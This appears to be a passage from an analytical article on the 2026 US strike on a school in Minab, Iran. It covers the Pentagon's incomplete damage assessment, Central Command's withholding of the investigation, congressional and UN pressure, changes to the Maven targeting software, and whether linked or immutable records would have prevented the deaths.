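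The military may not have kept the records needed to resolve this. Airwars (2026) and The Independent investigated an American strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A military spokesperson told them that the US had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If that was still true in 2026, the Minab investigators had to work out Maven's role from interviews and whatever other data had survived.

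Lawfare argues that the problem is the Pentagon's process, whether or not AI was part of it. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) implies that the process and AI's role in it are hard to separate, because AI can amplify an existing failure even if it didn't create the bad intelligence. An analysis in Defense One (2026) claims that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps.

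The amplification argument is persuasive even though the evidence for it in this case is circumstantial. If one listing in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit such a site every ten days on average, and a force that strikes 1,000 will average one a day. Faster software therefore makes it more urgent to correct old data, even if the software works perfectly.

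### A review that stopped partway

After a strike, the military normally carries out a battle damage assessment in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), examine all the relevant images and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

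In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reported for CNN in July that the first two stages were complete within a week and indicated that the US was responsible. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third. Cohen's three unnamed sources said this was unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

A US official disputed that anything improper had happened, telling CNN that the initial review had shown the need for a full investigation independent of Central Command and the agencies involved in the strike. The official said this investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of CNN's sources said they could have. The official's point about independence is reasonable, since the DIA had supplied the faulty data and would have been reviewing its own work. But an outside investigator could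 still have used the DIA's analysis as evidence, and would have known to treat it with caution.

A general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon has not named, ran the investigation. According to members of Congress, the general submitted an initial report in April. Central Command, which had ordered the strike, then kept the report and so controlled the findings. The US official said the command needed to examine the matter further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

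CNN's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviewing service members, and that only a handful of officers could see it. This restriction was a practical problem as well as a political one, because commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used the information to avoid another such error.

The sources suspected that officials feared embarrassment. In 2025 the DIA assessed American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites without waiting for a request from Central Command, and its analysis contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. These events make the suspicion plausible, but they do not prove that fear of embarrassment was the reason nobody ordered a third-stage assessment of Minab.

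The military has disclosed such errors much faster in the past. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

### Demands from Congress and the UN

In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). He said it was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. The fence and separate entrances make that description questionable, although AP's analysis places the school within the same walled compound as the base.

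In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper asking for an unclassified version of the investigation's findings within a week and a plan to prevent a repeat, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Reuters, 2026). The Pentagon replied only that the investigation was continuing. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, also told AP that Congress had not received enough information. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026) reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would withhold three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he provides details.

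More of the findings leaked in the autumn. On 19 September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the investigation who said the US knew within hours that it was responsible. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, but the claim broadly fits what a US official told AP. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been almost finished for months.

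The Pentagon had not released the review by the time of the elections. On 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, O'Connor (2026) wrote in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not published the findings. No release was known as of early December.

In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission concluded that the US had aimed at the school building, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. It accused the attackers of recklessness, not of knowing the building was a school, and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". Not every court would accept recklessness as sufficient for this crime.

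The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible. But according to Shalev, the mission had written to Washington three times and received no answer, so the US passed up the chance to correct any errors. Outside evidence could show that the building was recognisable as a school, but not which warnings appeared on a commander's screen or who dismissed them. That information would matter most in deciding whether any individual had been reckless.

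### What Central Command changed

Central Command began correcting its procedures while its report remained secret. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* relays a September Bloomberg report that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more public information and has stricter rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

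These changes address the reported causes, and the stricter refresh rules may matter most if commanders cannot easily bypass them. But the changes only narrow the gap that reportedly isolated the 2019 note, because Maven still cannot correct the official target database. If an analyst uses Maven to establish that a barracks has become a clinic, another command could still act on the old listing until someone updates the official database.

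The reported changes do not address who may see an investigation or when the Pentagon must publish it. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after grave civilian harm.

### What an immutable log would have changed

No published account alleges that anyone altered or deleted a record of the Minab strike. An immutable log would therefore not have prevented any of the known failures, but shared site identifiers, or a rule blocking orders without a written reason, might have. The table assumes that the anonymous accounts are accurate.

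| Reported failure | Likely effect of a log | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note had no link to the target database | Might have prevented it | A shared site number could have brought the note to the approver's screen |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Would have documented it | Prevention would need software that blocked the order until a named officer gave a reason |
| Nobody updated the listing after several reviews | Would have documented it | The entry would preserve the listing and the date of its last check |
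| Target vetting may not have taken place | Would have documented it | The entry would show whether anyone requested it |
| Maven's part is unclear | Would have prevented the uncertainty among investigators | The entry would contain the recommendation and the software version |
| Nobody ordered the third-stage assessment | No effect | A log cannot order a review |
| Central Command restricted access and kept the report | No effect | Only a rule giving outsiders access would help |
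| The president blamed Iran | No effect while the log stayed secret | The entry would contradict him only if someone released it |

Tamper-evidence could still be useful as a precaution. Central Command has controlled the records since the spring, and if a hash of them had been lodged with an outside witness on 28 February, a future inquiry could check whether they had been altered.

The case for better-linked records is that a specific warning is harder to dismiss than a general one. An alert that data is old may appear beside hundreds of targets, most of them still military, so a hurried commander can assume that this one probably is too. A note that the building is now a primary school rules out that assumption. No published evidence suggests that anyone in the chain of command wanted to hit a school, so it is reasonable to think that a clear note on the right screen would have stopped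 the strike. The information had existed for seven years, and connecting two systems is an ordinary engineering task.

The opposing argument is that the military already had enough information to avoid the strike. Satellite images showed the entrances and the sports field, a software prompt called for a new check, and commanders reportedly chose speed. A linked note might also have gone unopened among the other information on screen. Missing records were not the obstacle after the strike either, since the first two stages of assessment had pointed to American responsibility within a week. What happened next depended on who controlled the findings. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides.

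The argument for linked records explains the deaths better than haste does, provided that the 2019 note identified a school. If the note recorded only new walls and gates, haste is the better explanation, because the note would have been just another reason to look again. Publishing its wording would do much to settle this.

The victims' families still have no official account, and haste and poor records cannot explain why. A rule could require the DIA to carry out the third-stage assessment whenever a strike reportedly kills civilians, and an office outside the command could publish an unclassified version by a fixed date. The rule would also have to protect the DIA analysts who write the assessment, since those who had seen what happened to General Kruse would have reason to be careful about what they put in it.
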